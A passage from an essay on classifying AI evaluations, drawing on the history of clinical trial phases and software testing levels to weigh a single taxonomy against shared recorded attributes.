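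There seems to be no good account of who established these levels or how long they took to spread, so they are weak evidence about whether a field needs a regulator. But they suggest that categories are easier to use when they match how people already divide their work.

AI evaluators can borrow some of the levels used in software testing. Xia and colleagues recommend ordinary unit tests for the parts of a product that don't use AI, such as its interface. A company can also run system and acceptance tests on a refund chatbot, because it can write down what the chatbot should do. The levels are less suitable for a general-purpose model, which has no complete specification and no single customer to accept it.

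### What AI evaluation lacks

The history of drug trials suggests four conditions that helped the phases take hold. AI evaluation meets some of them in part.

| Condition | Drug trials in 1963 | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator with power over products | The FDA had to approve new drugs | The EU has legal powers, but NIST's guidance is voluntary |
| A decision that depends on the category | Review and approval | Mainly decisions under companies' own safety frameworks |
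| Stages that experts already recognised | Yes | Partly, such as tests before and after safeguards |
| A disaster that overcame political resistance | Thalidomide | Nothing comparable |

The phases became standard even though several of the same obstacles existed in 1963, so this history is also a rough test of the six explanations. The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled" studies but defined neither term, and the FDA didn't issue regulations on the subject until 1970. The records were also poor. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that most of the older studies were "inadequate beyond belief". Drug companies, doctors and regulators also wanted different things from a trial.

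The most important obstacle is probably that no authority bases decisions on the categories, and the least important is probably thin records. But this ranking rests on the single case of drug trials, and drugs differ from AI in ways that could change it. A drug is normally the same compound in every phase, while a developer may update a model several times a year, so changes to what is being tested may be a more serious obstacle for AI than they were in medicine. Drug trials also have a natural order, since it is safer to give a new drug to 50 people before giving it to 5,000. A gradual release of an AI system has a similar order, but a set of benchmarks does not.

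Researchers could measure some of these causes directly by asking people from several fields to classify the same 100 evaluations, giving some people a shared glossary, some complete records, and some both. If the glossary greatly improved agreement but the records did not, vocabulary would be the bigger problem. This experiment couldn't measure the effect of authority, which would require comparing evaluation reports from before and after a regulator made a set of categories compulsory.

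### Whether a single taxonomy is desirable

Supporters of a single taxonomy can argue that it would make safety results easier to compare. With agreed categories, a reader could tell at once when two companies' results come from different kinds of test, and which kinds each company has left out. Companies would then find it harder to report only the kinds of test they do well on.

Agreed categories would also make legal duties clearer. A provider required to evaluate a model for systemic risks could find out in advance whether a benchmark was enough or whether it also needed red-teaming.

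A taxonomy can also reveal gaps. One team in explainable AI divided evaluations into human-centred and computer-centred ones, and noted that the field leans towards evaluations that don't involve people. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* adds that researchers rarely measure whether users trust a system or understand how it works.

Opponents worry about setting the categories too early. If lawmakers had set them when most evaluations checked a model's answers against an answer key, there might have been no category for an agent's behaviour over a long task. The clinical trial phases make this worry more credible, because people still use them decades after ICH called them inadequate. Their continued use also shows that imperfect categories can be useful for a long time.

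If certain categories of test were required, a company could also appear thorough by running one easy test in each. Abdu and Jacobs argue that making AI evaluations more like standards would not fix the problems with using evaluations to govern AI, and could give them authority they haven't earned. They want experts in the relevant harms and members of the public to help set proper standards for what AI systems should achieve, and evaluators to then test whether systems meet them. They also warn that large companies in other industries have sometimes supported complex standards because these make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

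A general scheme may also neglect the context in which a system is used. Two chatbots could get the same score on the same type of test, even though one advises patients at home and the other drafts notes for a doctor to check.

Some of these objections apply more to compulsory tests and pass marks than to classification. Calling a drug trial "Phase II" doesn't mean that it was well designed or that the drug works. A scheme could likewise name types of AI evaluation without implying that any evaluation is sound or requiring anyone to run a particular test. But box-ticking would become a real danger if a law required one test of each type.

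A middle position is to agree on a set of attributes that evaluators should record, and let people build several groupings on them. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) similarly says that its own taxonomy is the product of subjective judgements and that other classifications could complement it. ICH's 1997 guidance uses two groupings together, classifying each study by both phase and objective. Its chart of phases against objectives shows which types of study are usual in each phase and which are possible but less common.

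The records in *Every Eval Ever* already include some of the attributes that AI evaluators would need, such as how the evaluator accessed the model and what the metric means. Evaluators can also add results for individual questions. Bordes and colleagues' factsheets cover more kinds of evaluation, but people have to fill them in.

Shared attributes would help people compare evaluations and find gaps, but they would do much less for legal certainty, because a law that requires a certain type of evaluation still has to define it. People would also have to agree on which attributes to record, and nobody could group old evaluations by an attribute that evaluators had not recorded. Shared attributes still seem better than a single tree while AI systems are changing so quickly, because people can add an attribute without disturbing existing groupings, whereas adding a branch to a tree may mean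 reclassifying everything near it. If a regulator later needs fixed categories for a particular decision, it can define them using attributes that evaluators already record.
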